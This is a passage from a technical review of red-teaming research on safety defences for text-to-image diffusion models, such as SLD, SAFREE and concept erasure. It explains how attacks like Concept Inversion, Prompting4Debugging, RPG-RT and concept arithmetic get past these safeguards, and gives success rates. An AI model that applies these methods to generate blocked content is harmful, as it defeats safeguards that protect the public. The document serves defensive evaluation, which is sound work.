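| Golf ball | 96.2% | 45.2% | 88.4% | 60.2% | 98.8% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 4.0% | 9.4% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
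| Average of ten | 77.9% | 28.6% | 76.2% | 23.0% | 79.5% |

On average, the attack raised recognition from 28.6 to 76.2 per cent for negative prompts and from 23.0 to 79.5 per cent for SLD-Medium. The undefended model scored 77.9 per cent when given the objects' names, so the attack removed almost all of each defence's average effect. Recognition of cassette players was poor even without a defence, so their low figures reflect the generator or the classifier.

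The result was similar for artistic styles. Fifty people compared generated pictures with real works and rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that the styles matched. The average rating across the methods rose from 1.31 with the artist's name to 3.85 with the learned vector.

This result shows most clearly why an attack has to be adaptive. The standard attack and the successful one had the same access to the model and both searched for a vector, but the successful attack included the defence's formula in its objective. A tester who had stopped at ordinary textual inversion could truthfully have reported that negative prompts withstood a white-box attack that broke five other methods. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in tests of classifier defences. Here the standard attack failed because it optimised the wrong objective, so gradient masking is not needed to explain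 the failure.

Of the seven methods, the guidance defences had the highest recognition rates after the attack. In the 2023 version of the paper by Pham and colleagues, the learned vectors brought recognition to between 40.3 and 60.1 per cent on the models with edited weights, well below the rates for negative prompts and SLD-Medium. This is unsurprising, since the guidance defences leave intact the network's ability to generate churches and French horns.

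Pham and colleagues still call SLD the hardest of the seven methods to circumvent, mainly because of its strongest setting, Max. Their attack overcame the Weak and Medium settings and, in most cases, Strong, but it struggled with Max. They also say that SLD-Max can completely change what an image shows. It may therefore resist the attack partly because its images don't follow the prompt, which would also frustrate people with harmless requests.

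Evidence on how much SLD-Max damages ordinary images is mixed. In a user study by Schramowski and colleagues, people judged its images as good as the originals or better about 64 per cent of the time. Yu and Moon found that FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs (lower is better), rose from 19.36 without a defence to 33.85 with SLD-Max, the worst result among the defences they compared. If SLD-Max degrades images from harmless prompts this much, it would be hard to leave on by default.

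### Prompts that a person could type

An attacker who can only type prompts cannot use a learned vector. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) therefore searched for attacks made of real tokens, the words and word pieces that a text encoder accepts, in *Prompting4Debugging*. The resulting prompts may read oddly, but anyone could enter them into a text box.

The search gives an undefended copy of Stable Diffusion an ordinary prompt that produces the unwanted concept, and gives the defended generator a trial prompt. Both generators predict the noise in the same half-noised latent, and the search adjusts the trial prompt to bring the two predictions closer. If the predictions match, the defended generator should produce much the same picture as the undefended one. Because words cannot change by small amounts, the search adjusts continuous vectors and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest entries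 in the vocabulary. One version writes a new prompt from scratch, while the other keeps the original and inserts extra tokens.

The attacker needs white-box access to run the search but can submit the resulting prompt anywhere. Chin and colleagues included only prompts that originally produced the concept without the defence but not with it. They generated three images from each optimised prompt and counted a success if a classifier found the concept in any of them. Their attack success rate is therefore the share of previously blocked prompts that got past the defence after optimisation.

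Chin and colleagues mostly tested prompts for nudity, on SLD, negative prompts and Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a weight-editing method from Gandikota and colleagues. The table also gives results for random tokens inserted without optimisation. Where a cell has two figures, Chin and colleagues searched for prompts first with the defence on and then with it off. They always tested the resulting prompts with the defence on.

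| Defence | Random tokens inserted | Optimised tokens inserted (on → off) | New prompt (on → off) | Either search, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (edited weights) | 14.13% | 47.19% | 50.65% | 66.58% |
| SLD-Strong | 23.12% | 37.84% → 42.79% | 34.03% → 50.25% | 55.29% |
| SLD-Max | 22.94% | 38.69% → 39.11% | 25.67% → 40.98% | 52.66% |
| Negative prompt | 18.24% | 20.36% → 32.46% | 25.44% → 27.93% | 40.98% |

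Together, the two searches found typed prompts that overcame SLD-Max in more than half of the cases. Pham and colleagues had found this setting the hardest to overcome. On a wider set of 1,667 inappropriate prompts, the combined success rate against it was 40.93 per cent.

Chin and colleagues tested negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and everything else on version 1.4, so the table does not compare the defences fairly. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the developers of version 2.0 had filtered sexual material out of its training data. The lower rate that makes negative prompts look like the strongest defence in the table may therefore be due as much to the model as to the defence.

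Chin and colleagues' results suggest that their optimiser missed prompts and vectors that would have worked against the guidance defences. Against negative prompts, inserting optimised tokens succeeded only about two percentage points more often than inserting random ones. Against SLD-Max, shuffling the words of the original prompt worked in 27.74 per cent of cases, slightly more often than writing a new prompt by optimisation. They also optimised free vectors without converting them to words, which gives the attacker strictly more options, but this usually did no better and sometimes did much worse.

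The experiment with the defence switched off during the search supports this, as the success rate rose for all three guidance defences and both versions of the search, by as much as 16 percentage points. Chin and colleagues suggest that the safety term restricts which prompts the search can explore. They call this "information obfuscation" and compare it to gradient masking. Part of SLD's apparent robustness came from hindering the optimiser, which an attacker can avoid by leaving SLD out until the search is finished.

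This seems to contradict Pham and colleagues, who succeeded only after they included the defence in the objective. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks faced different versions of the problem. Pham and colleagues suppressed an object by its name and then tried to learn the same object, so a vector learned without accounting for the defence pointed almost exactly in the direction the defence steers away from. Chin and colleagues were trying to reproduce particular pictures under a broadly worded defence, and one picture can be described in many ways, some of them far from the forbidden terms. They also searched over discrete tokens, and a complicated objective is more likely to misdirect that kind of search.

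Their results for ordinary textual inversion fit this explanation. They trained the vectors on an undefended model and found success rates of 8.13 per cent against negative prompts, 13.73 per cent against SLD-Max and 35.71 per cent against SLD-Strong. Ignoring the defence therefore worked poorly for a single all-purpose vector, though it helped the search for prompts tailored to each picture. A tester cannot know in advance whether ignoring the defence will work better than including it, so a thorough test of a guidance defence should try both.

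The rates in the table also depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Chin and colleagues searched for new prompts at three lengths, with the guidance defences switched off during the search. No single length was best against every defence, and combining the results from all three raised the success rate to 66.34 per cent against SLD-Max, 77.98 per cent against SLD-Strong and 60.01 per cent against negative prompts.

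Many prompts also worked against defences other than the one they were made for. Of the new prompts that beat ESD, about 95 per cent also beat SLD-Max and 62 per cent beat negative prompts, but only about 18 per cent of the prompts that beat SLD-Max also beat ESD. Some of the prompts also worked on closed commercial image generators. Later researchers have reused these prompts as a static attack set, but because transfer is uneven, a new defence's score will depend on which older system the prompts were made for.

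### Repairs to the safety term

More recent work has tried to fix SLD's weaknesses by changing how it chooses and applies its correction. Yu and Moon found that the cap of 1 in SLD's formula limits the correction even for prompts that need a stronger one, and that raising the threshold spreads the correction over the whole image instead of strengthening it where it matters. They also found that the weights grow as the prompted prediction moves away from the safety concept, so the correction can be weakest where the image most resembles what SLD should remove.

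SP-Guard, their replacement, measures how risky a prompt is during the first few denoising steps by comparing the direction in which the prompt moves the prediction with the direction for each forbidden concept. The closest match sets the strength of the correction. A mask limits the correction to the parts of the latent that the forbidden concept affects most. SP-Guard then reduces the strength in later steps to avoid visible flaws.

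In Yu and Moon's results, SP-Guard balances safety and image quality better than SLD-Max but is little safer overall. Their main measure is the percentage of images flagged, averaged across four classifiers. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, SP-Guard scored 25.45 per cent and SLD-Max 33.83 per cent. SLD-Max did better on the other three prompt sets, including MMA-Diffusion, where it scored 41.92 per cent to SP-Guard's 48.58 per cent. SP-Guard changed ordinary images far less, with an FID of 20.78.

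All of these prompts came from existing collections, and Yu and Moon did not build an attack against SP-Guard. The risk score would be an obvious target because SP-Guard does not revise it after the first few steps. A prompt that looked harmless during those steps would receive only a weak correction for the rest of the process.

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) turned Concept Inversion into a defence in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They found that adding SLD to a model whose developers had already edited its weights often helped little and sometimes made matters worse. SLD relies on the model's response to the forbidden words, and the edits had suppressed that response. They therefore replaced the written safety concept with a vector learned from example images, which captures how the edited model still represents the concept.

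On 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, one edited model produced safe images 71.58 per cent of the time, both with and without ordinary SLD. With the learned vector, this rose to 98.95 per cent, although the images resembled the original model's output less closely. The experiment again used fixed prompts. An attacker had already found a vector that the written safety concept missed, so another attacker might find one that the learned vector misses. Shin and colleagues did not rerun Concept Inversion to check.

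*When Safety Collides* (2026) also argues that the directions for different kinds of harm in SLD's twenty-term safety concept can partly cancel when SLD combines them. In the paper's supplement, 500 prompts for sexual content produced harmful images 67.2 per cent of the time without a defence. SLD reduced the rate to 3.2 per cent when its safety concept contained only the matching category, but only to 48.8 per cent when it contained all categories. With only the "hate" category, the rate was 72.4 per cent, slightly higher than with no defence.

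The proposed fix, conflict-aware guidance, computes a separate direction for each category at every step, then applies SLD using only the category whose direction most closely matches the prompt's. On prompts from T2VSafetyBench, which was originally written for video generators, it reduced the rate of harmful images from 25.2 to 9.8 per cent.

*When Safety Collides* evaluates the method on four existing prompt collections. Its robustness check varies the defender's list of keywords but not the attacker's prompts. The figures for mismatched categories show that the correction could be almost useless if a prompt for one kind of content led the method to select another category, so an attack on the selection step would be worth trying.

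The most recent repair, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), observes that SLD uses the same description of forbidden content to define what to avoid, help detect it, supply the correction and affect how long the correction lasts. This works poorly when harmful and harmless features overlap. At each step, the new method assesses the state of the image, then applies a direct correction, removes the part of the correction that would damage harmless content, or adds nothing and lets SLD continue as usual.

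Added to SLD, the method greatly reduced the share of images that a nudity classifier flagged:

| Prompt collection | SLD | SLD with Decoupled Safety Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) | 48.1% | 8.9% |
| UnlearnDiff (116 prompts) | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion (1,000 prompts) | 88.1% | 16.9% |

Five people who did not know which method had produced each image labelled 15.3 per cent of the MMA-Diffusion images unsafe, close to the classifier's 16.9 per cent, so the improvement on these prompts is unlikely to come from a quirk of the classifier. But the prompts come from published collections made to attack earlier systems, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges, and the paper reports no attack designed for the new method. The scores are also hard to compare across papers. On MMA-Diffusion, Yu and Moon's figures for SLD range from 41.92 to 63.98 per cent depending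 on its strength, below this paper's 88.1 per cent, partly because the two papers count unsafe images differently.

Conflict-aware guidance selects a category and Decoupled Safety Control selects a response, and an ordinary gradient can't be used to work out how to change either choice. An unmodified Concept Inversion attack might fail against these newer methods for that reason alone, and testers could mistake the failure for robustness. Testers could replace each choice with a smooth approximation during the search, or, like Chin and colleagues, leave the safety term off during the search and turn it on to test the finished prompt.

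## SAFREE and an attacker that learns from outputs alone

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the denoiser's predictions away from a concept. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) removes the concept from the text embedding before the denoiser receives it. It needs no training, works on both image and video generators, and stopped far more prompts from published attack collections than SLD did.

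SAFREE did much worse against an attack that could adapt to it. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) built RPG-RT, a language model that learns from a system's responses how to rewrite prompts, without knowing which defence the system uses. When RPG-RT attacked a generator protected by SAFREE, 95 per cent of the resulting images contained what SAFREE should have removed.

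### From keywords to a cleaned embedding

A SAFREE user lists some words or phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Van Gogh" and "Vincent". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix C. The concept subspace consists of every vector that scaling and adding the columns can produce. One keyword gives a line and two normally give a plane. The matrix

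P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

picks out the part of any vector that lies in this subspace. Multiplying a vector by I − P_C, where I is the identity matrix, leaves the part at right angles to it.

SAFREE then finds the tokens that pull the prompt towards the subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the rest, and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If the average moves away when "Gogh" is missing, "Gogh" was pulling the prompt towards the concept. SAFREE flags a token when the distance without it is more than 1 per cent above the mean distance for the other tokens. Because this test compares tokens only with each other, SAFREE flags none of them if every token in the prompt is equally related to the concept.

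The flagged tokens get new vectors, and the others keep their old ones:

p_proj = P_I (I − P_C) p

p_safe = m ⊙ p_proj + (1 − m) ⊙ p

Here p is the text embedding, m is 1 for flagged tokens and 0 for others, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. P_I is a second projection, onto the space spanned by the leave-one-out averages, to keep the new vectors close to the rest of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing flagged tokens with blanks, but this disrupted the prompt and gave worse images.

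The cleaned embedding guides only the first few denoising steps, after which the sampler returns to the original one. The number of steps is t′, rounded to a whole number:

t′ = γ · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

The cosine is 1 when the projection changes nothing and falls as the change grows, so a heavily altered prompt gets more protected steps. Yoon and colleagues set γ to 10 throughout, which gives 5 steps for an unchanged embedding and 7 for one rotated by 90 degrees. A generator that takes 50 or 100 steps therefore uses the original prompt for most of them. The filter can still work because the early steps determine an image's overall content.

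Finally, SAFREE adjusts the denoiser's latent features. It compares their low-frequency parts, which carry broad shapes, colour and style, under the original and cleaned embeddings, and scales some of them down. The paper's text describes scaling down the features that are weaker under the cleaned embedding, but the equation scales down the stronger ones.

The projection provides most of SAFREE's protection. On prompts from Prompting4Debugging (P4D), the attack by Chin and colleagues, token selection and projection alone cut the attack success rate from 98.7 to 41.7 per cent, and using every component cut it to 38.4 per cent. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, the corresponding rates were 95.7, 59.7 and 58.5 per cent. SAFREE's protection therefore depends mainly on how well a few keywords capture the concept.

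### Why half the concept can remain

An example with two-number vectors shows what can go wrong. Suppose the keyword points along (1, 0), so SAFREE removes that direction. Suppose also that the generator paints like Van Gogh to the extent that a token points along (0.8, 0.6). A flagged token at (0.6, 0.8) produces a response of

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

Projection sets the token's first number to zero, which leaves (0, 0.8). The response is now

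0 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Half of the style survives, although the token no longer has any component in the keyword's direction. The result depends heavily on which token the tester tries:

| Token | Response before projection | Response after projection |
|---|---|---|
| The keyword, (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0 |
| The flagged token, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| A token at right angles to the keyword, (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

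The projection does not affect the token in the last row, and an attacker can search for that token. Someone who tests only the keyword will miss this and conclude that the defence is perfect. Among tokens of length 1, the defence lowers the strongest response an attacker can get by only 40 per cent, from 1 to 0.6.

In general, projection removes a concept completely only if the direction the generator responds to lies entirely within the keyword subspace. Adding keywords can cover more of that direction, but each one removes another part of the embedding that harmless prompts may also need.

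The example assumes that P_I changes nothing. In practice, P_I can restore some of what the first projection removed. In the extreme case where the prompt's averages all lay on the token's line, P_I would move (0, 0.8) to (0.384, 0.512), and the response would rise from 0.48 to 0.61. The formula therefore does not guarantee that the cleaned vector is at right angles to the concept subspace, although Yoon and colleagues describe it that way.

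Real generators do not respond along a single straight direction. The text encoder also mixes information between tokens, so the vectors that SAFREE leaves unchanged may carry part of the concept. The example therefore shows how a concept can survive, but it can't be used to predict how much of the concept will remain.

### Leftover directions in models with edited weights

Experiments on weight editing show the same gap between a word and the concept it names. In *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that suppressed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him but still produced it for "Starry Night". After another method, UCE, erased cars, a classifier recognised one in 4.73 per cent of images when the prompt said "automobile", but in 37.25 per cent for three synonyms. The paper's own method, SAFER, learns the direction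 from pictures instead of words and builds the projection into the weights. With SAFER, the figures were 10.35 per cent for the name and 12.08 per cent for the synonyms, so a direction learned from pictures seems to generalise better than one taken from a keyword.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, looked for the directions that remain after a concept has supposedly been erased. Their attack, SubAttack, needs white-box access to an edited model and example pictures of the concept. Like the Concept Inversion attack by Pham and colleagues, it learns a token vector that brings the concept back. But SubAttack's vector must be a weighted sum of existing vocabulary vectors, with no negative weights, so a person can read what it is made of. When the erased concept was churches, the sum included "abbey" and the Scots word "kirk". SubAttack then removes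 the learned direction from the whole vocabulary and learns another at right angles to it, repeating until it has five.

When prompted directly for churches, the edited model ESD produced them in 9.33 per cent of test cases. SubAttack raised that rate to 91.33 per cent, and raised the rate for UCE from 6.55 to 82.67 per cent. SubAttack had five tries at each case, one per vector, whereas Concept Inversion had one and still reached about 82 per cent on both models. The extra vectors were therefore not essential for breaking the models, but they show that several separate directions restore the same concept.

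Vectors learned on the edited models also produced churches in the original Stable Diffusion in 84 to 93 per cent of cases. The associations must therefore have been there before anyone edited the weights. SAFREE leaves those original weights in place, so the associations remain.

In the same study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues turned the attack into a defence, SubDefense, which projects the learned directions out of the vocabulary. SubDefense works much like SAFREE, but it takes its directions from attacks on the model and can remove far more of them. They removed 100 directions from vectors of 768 numbers and then ran SubAttack again from scratch. The attack's success rate for churches fell from 91.33 to 40.22 per cent on ESD and from 82.67 to 3.22 per cent on UCE.

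Concept Inversion, which can use any vector, was much harder to stop. When ESD had erased nudity, SubDefense reduced the attack's success rate only from 85.11 to 75.67 per cent, even though it also projected the attacker's new vector. Removing more directions lowered the rate to 8.89 per cent, but ordinary images deteriorated more sharply once more than 100 directions were removed.

There may be no complete list of directions to remove. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with different pictures or random seeds and compared the resulting 100-direction subspaces. The overlap was about 0.31, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones would score 0.13, so the subspaces shared some structure but each also contained much that the others lacked.

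These experiments used edited models and changed token vectors before the text encoder processed them, whereas SAFREE changes the encoder's output. They make it unlikely that a short list of keywords covers every direction an attacker could use, but they do not measure how much of a concept SAFREE leaves behind.

### How SAFREE did on fixed prompts

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on five existing prompt collections, with nudity as the unwanted concept and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced an image containing nudity. The table also includes MACE, the strongest of the weight-editing methods they compared.

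| Prompt collection | No defence | SLD-Max | SAFREE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 74.2% | 38.4% | 14.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 83.7% | 58.5% | 18.3% |
| UnlearnDiff | 69.7% | 47.9% | 28.2% | 17.6% |

SAFREE beat SLD-Max on every collection and changed ordinary images less. MACE blocked more than SAFREE but damaged image quality. In a test on art styles, GPT-4o had to pick the artist from five names, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. It recognised Van Gogh in 95 per cent of undefended images and 35 per cent of those made with SAFREE. Recognition of the other artists fell from 95 to 85 per cent.

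None of the five prompt collections was designed against SAFREE. Ordinary users wrote the I2P prompts. Chin and colleagues tuned the P4D prompts against ESD, SLD and negative prompts, though Yoon and colleagues do not separate their results by target. Cao and colleagues describe UnlearnDiff as another attack on generators with a safety mechanism, Ring-A-Bell as one that uses CLIP's text encoder as its reference, and MMA-Diffusion as one aimed at safety checkers. All four attacks predate SAFREE, and Yoon and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat it. Their finding that more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still worked is therefore more informative than the low scores on the other collections.

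The MMA-Diffusion prompts did worse on newer generators even without SAFREE. They succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 50.1 per cent on SDXL and 52.8 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3. The prompts may have suited the older model better. The developers' own precautions may also explain some of the drop on Stable Diffusion 3, which Cao and colleagues class as a safety-aligned model. With SAFREE, the rates on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 were 16.9 and 16.5 per cent. These look far better than the older model's 58.5 per cent partly because fewer of the prompts worked to begin with.

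For video, Yoon and colleagues applied SAFREE to two open generators, ZeroScope and CogVideoX, and tested them on 296 prompts from the SafeSora dataset that request unsafe clips. GPT-4o classified each clip based on 16 of its frames, and the table shows the share classified as unsafe.

| Category | ZeroScope | ZeroScope with SAFREE | CogVideoX | CogVideoX with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 71.7% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 59.0% |
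| Terrorism | 76.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| Racism | 73.3% | 57.8% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Sexual content | 51.5% | 18.2% | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| Animal abuse | 66.7% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 48.1% |

The percentages fit category sizes of 166, 25, 45, 33 and 27 requests, which add up to 296. With the categories weighted by size, SAFREE reduced the overall rate from 70 to 47 per cent on ZeroScope and from 79 to 55 per cent on CogVideoX. No optimiser had tuned these requests to get past a defence, but about half still worked. SAFREE protected best against sexual content and least against racism, perhaps because a few keywords describe sexual content more fully than racism.

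Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail when a prompt implies the unwanted content instead of stating it. A language model is well suited to writing such prompts.

### Training an attacker on refusals and pictures

RPG-RT needs only black-box access. It starts with an ordinary prompt for the unwanted concept, and a language model writes several new versions of that prompt. The attacker submits them all and uses an automatic detector to sort the responses into refusals, pictures without the concept and pictures with it.

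Three categories are too coarse to learn from efficiently, so Cao and colleagues added a scoring model that compares pictures within the same category. It gives one score for how strongly the concept appears and another for how well the rest of the picture matches what an undefended generator would have made. Without the second score, the language model could learn to produce the same successful picture for every request.

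The scores and categories determine which of two rewrites did better. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the language model to make it more likely to write the better one. This cycle runs ten times. Pictures with the concept always rank above other responses, but a picture without it does not automatically rank above a refusal. A refusal may mean that the generator produced the concept and a filter caught it, in which case the prompt had already got past any defence inside the generator.

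Cao and colleagues report that the attack needs 9,000 queries, compared with 1,800 for P4D, 1,500 for an earlier black-box attack called SneakyPrompt and 30,000 for FLIRT, which also uses a language model. The 9,000 figure matches 30 prompts with 30 rewrites each per round for ten rounds. The same calculation gives 28,500 queries for the 95 prompts in the SAFREE test. Training took about 24 hours, but the finished model can rewrite a new prompt in about two seconds without further queries.

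The operator of a hosted service could notice so many related requests, but not if the attacker trains RPG-RT on a local copy of the same open generator and defence.

### What the adaptive test found

Cao and colleagues tested RPG-RT and older attacks on 19 image systems, including SAFREE, again mostly with nudity as the unwanted concept. They made 30 images from each rewritten prompt. The table gives the share of all images that contained the concept, except in the "any of 30" column, which gives the share of prompts that succeeded at least once. "Two layers" means SLD-Strong plus Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter, and "three layers" adds a classifier that screens the prompt. Neither combination includes SAFREE.

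| Attack | SAFREE | SAFREE, any of 30 | SLD-Max | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 16.77% | 71.28% | 15.72% | 10.33% | 1.33% |
| P4D, tokens inserted | 22.39% | 75.79% | 18.07% | 14.11% | 3.78% |
| P4D, new prompt | 17.19% | 70.53% | 23.93% | 13.56% | 3.56% |
| SneakyPrompt | 12.98% | 69.47% | 12.53% | 14.56% | 4.78% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 64.42% | 100% | 44.88% | 2.11% | 0% |
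| FLIRT | 37.02% | 63.16% | 26.14% | 12.78% | 5.67% |
| RPG-RT | 95.02% | 100% | 41.15% | 34.17% | 13.89% |

SAFREE looked safer than SLD-Max on all five fixed prompt collections, but the adaptive attack RPG-RT succeeded more than twice as often against SAFREE as against SLD-Max. A ranking based on old prompts can therefore be wrong about which defence is harder to break.

SAFREE was also weak against older attacks when the attacker could make repeated attempts. Four of the six older attacks succeeded on fewer than a quarter of images, but each of those four succeeded at least once within 30 images for about 70 per cent of its prompts. Ring-A-Bell succeeded with every prompt and needed 1.94 attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for RPG-RT.

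For Ring-A-Bell against SAFREE, Yoon and colleagues measured 11.4 per cent and Cao and colleagues measured 64.42 per cent, which are hard to reconcile. For MMA-Diffusion, Yoon and colleagues had the higher figure, 58.5 per cent compared with 16.77 per cent. The two groups started from different prompts and may have configured the detector or SAFREE differently, so the 95 per cent should not be read as a precise property of SAFREE.

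SAFREE was tested against P4D, which is a white-box attack, so it did face a white-box test in a limited sense. P4D's prompts have different perplexity scores (a language model's measure of how unnatural a text is) on SAFREE and two other defences, which suggests that Cao and colleagues ran a new search for each defence. The scores for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell are identical on all three, so those prompts were probably the same each time. But Cao and colleagues followed each attack's original procedure, and P4D's was written before SAFREE existed, so it wasn't designed to target SAFREE.

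That procedure fits SAFREE badly because SAFREE either flags a token or does not, and it rounds the number of protected steps to a whole number. As with the recent repairs to SLD, an ordinary gradient cannot show how to change either choice. A black-box attack also did far better than a white-box one, which is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. This is not conclusive here, because RPG-RT beat P4D on almost every system in the study, including some without such choices. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report a white-box attack built around SAFREE's own steps. Given what an attacker achieved from outputs alone, such an attack would be more useful for explaining why SAFREE fails than for testing whether it does.

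The reason is still uncertain. RPG-RT's prompts may have used directions that the keywords miss, as in the two-number example. They may have spread the concept so evenly across tokens that none stood out, or the original embedding may have restored the concept after the protected steps ended. The prompts read far more naturally than those of the older attacks, which fits the weakness to implied content that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. Recording which tokens SAFREE flagged and repeating the test with the cleaned embedding active at every step would help distinguish these explanations.

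### Learning one defence or learning to write better prompts

Much of what RPG-RT learned was specific to the defence it trained against, rather than a general skill at writing prompts. Cao and colleagues tested this by training it on one system and using it on another. Against Stable Diffusion's image filter, the model trained on that filter succeeded on 43.16 per cent of images, while the one trained on SLD-Strong succeeded on only 4 per cent. Against SLD-Strong, the rates were 76.95 per cent for the model trained on SLD-Strong and 23.82 per cent for the one trained on the filter. They did not include SAFREE in this experiment.

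RPG-RT's lead over older attacks varied. On 94 new prompts, without retraining, it succeeded on 69.50 per cent of images against SLD-Strong, compared with 69.15 per cent for Ring-A-Bell. For reproducing the Nike or Apple logo despite SLD-Strong, RPG-RT's success rate was 50.78 per cent, and the best older attack's was 15.67 per cent. For depicting a particular politician, the rates were 10.56 per cent for RPG-RT and 9.44 per cent for the best older attack. RPG-RT also got past three commercial image services more often than the older attacks did.

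Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, also trained a language model on a target's images, but to add endings to harmless prompts. Prompts that beat AdvUnlearn, a model whose weights its developers had hardened against attacks, worked against SLD-Max 77.05 per cent of the time, while those that beat SLD-Max worked against AdvUnlearn only 11.35 per cent of the time. The exact rates need some caution because the paper's printed definition of success is apparently the wrong way round. Chin and colleagues had found similarly uneven transfer. When Cao and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn, no older attack succeeded on more than 1.93 per cent of images, but RPG-RT succeeded on 40.35 per cent, which shows how much a test with weak attacks can overstate a defence's strength.

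### Layered defences and video

Adding layers reduced RPG-RT's success rate from 76.95 per cent of images against SLD-Strong alone to 34.17 per cent with the image filter added and 13.89 per cent with the prompt classifier as well. The images that got through all three layers also resembled the intended ones less. Their average similarity score was about 0.66, and Cao and colleagues consider a score of around 0.65 too low, since even unrelated images score about 0.5.

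A rate of 13.89 per cent per image is still high when an attacker can keep trying. If every prompt had that chance on each attempt, 78 per cent would succeed within ten attempts. The true figure is probably lower, because some prompts will fail almost every time while others account for most of the successes. When a filter blocks an attempt, the operator can count the refusal and act on it. SAFREE alone gives no such signal, because it returns an image whether or not it has detected anything.

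For video, Cao and colleagues attacked Open-Sora, an open text-to-video generator. Making a full clip for every query would have been slow, so they trained RPG-RT on single frames and generated complete videos only for the final test. RPG-RT succeeded in 67.33 per cent of cases, compared with 35.33 per cent for Ring-A-Bell, 23.33 per cent for FLIRT and 18.67 per cent for SneakyPrompt. Prompts learned from single frames evidently carry over to video, so an attacker can avoid much of the slow generation that might otherwise protect a video model from this kind of search. Cao and colleagues name no added defence on Open-Sora, so the experiment measures the generator's own resistance and doesn't show how SAFREE would perform on video against an attacker who adapts to it.

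## Combined prompts and recovered noise against defences that check one prompt

The attacks on Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and SAFREE all used a single prompt, though some replaced its words with learned embeddings. But a sampler can also combine several prompts in one image, or start from noise that an attacker has chosen. Many defences assume that an unwanted concept can come only from a single prompt. SAFREE cleans the prompt's embedding, and SLD compares the prompted prediction with the prediction for a forbidden description. Most concept erasure methods edit the weights so that the concept's name no longer produces it.

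Three studies used combined prompts or recovered noise to generate concepts that ordinary prompts no longer produced. Nearly all the models they attacked had edited weights, so only some of the findings apply to inference-time defences.

### Adding and subtracting prompts

Classifier-free guidance moves the prediction in the direction of one prompt. A sampler can add up the directions of several:

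ε̃(zₜ) = ε(zₜ, ∅) + Σⱼ wⱼ · [ε(zₜ, cⱼ) − ε(zₜ, ∅)]

A positive weight wⱼ adds the concept in prompt cⱼ, and a negative weight steers away from it. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, based their attacks on the observation that adding concept directions often combines their meanings. For example, the direction for "sports car" is close to the sum of the directions for "car" and "fast".

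Suppose a developer erases zebras with Ablating Concepts (AC), which trains the model to respond to "zebra" as it would to "horse". Petsiuk and Saenko describe the edited model's direction for any concept c as a mixture:

g(c) = λ(c) · y + (1 − λ(c)) · g\*(c)

Here g\*(c) is the original direction, y is the replacement (the direction for "horse"), and λ(c) is how strongly the edit affects c. Training changes the model's response only at "zebra", so λ is assumed to be close to 1 there and to shrink for concepts further away. A zebra-shaped cake is some distance from a zebra, and a plain cake is further away.

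The attacker therefore adds the direction for the zebra-shaped cake and subtracts the one for the cake. If λ is 1 for the zebra, 0.2 for the zebra-shaped cake and 0 for the cake (invented numbers), the result is

0.2 · g\*(horse) + 0.8 · [g\*(zebra) + g\*(cake)] − g\*(cake) = 0.8 · g\*(zebra) + 0.2 · g\*(horse) − 0.2 · g\*(cake)

The attack recovers most of the zebra direction, although the word "zebra" alone now gives a horse. Petsiuk and Saenko prove that the recovery becomes perfect as the distance between the two concepts approaches infinity, provided that their directions still combine by addition. Real concepts are a finite distance apart, and their directions combine this way only in some cases, so the proof explains why the attack can work but not how often it will.

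Another version subtracts the replacement:

g(zebra) − g(horse) = (1 − λ) · [g\*(zebra) − g\*(horse)]

With λ at 0.9 for "zebra", the edited difference is a tenth as long as the original but points the same way, so a larger weight can restore its length. The difference disappears only if λ is exactly 1.

Petsiuk and Saenko tested 15 objects and characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 20 prompts for each and five images per prompt. They counted an image as a success if CLIP rated it more similar to the concept's name than a set percentage of the original model's images, so the original model scores about 40 per cent at the 60th percentile and 10 per cent at the 90th. They report the attack results in bar charts without exact figures. At every threshold, the attacks produced the concept more often than ordinary prompts did. AC with its default amount of training was the easiest to defeat,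 and doubling the training made the attacks less successful.

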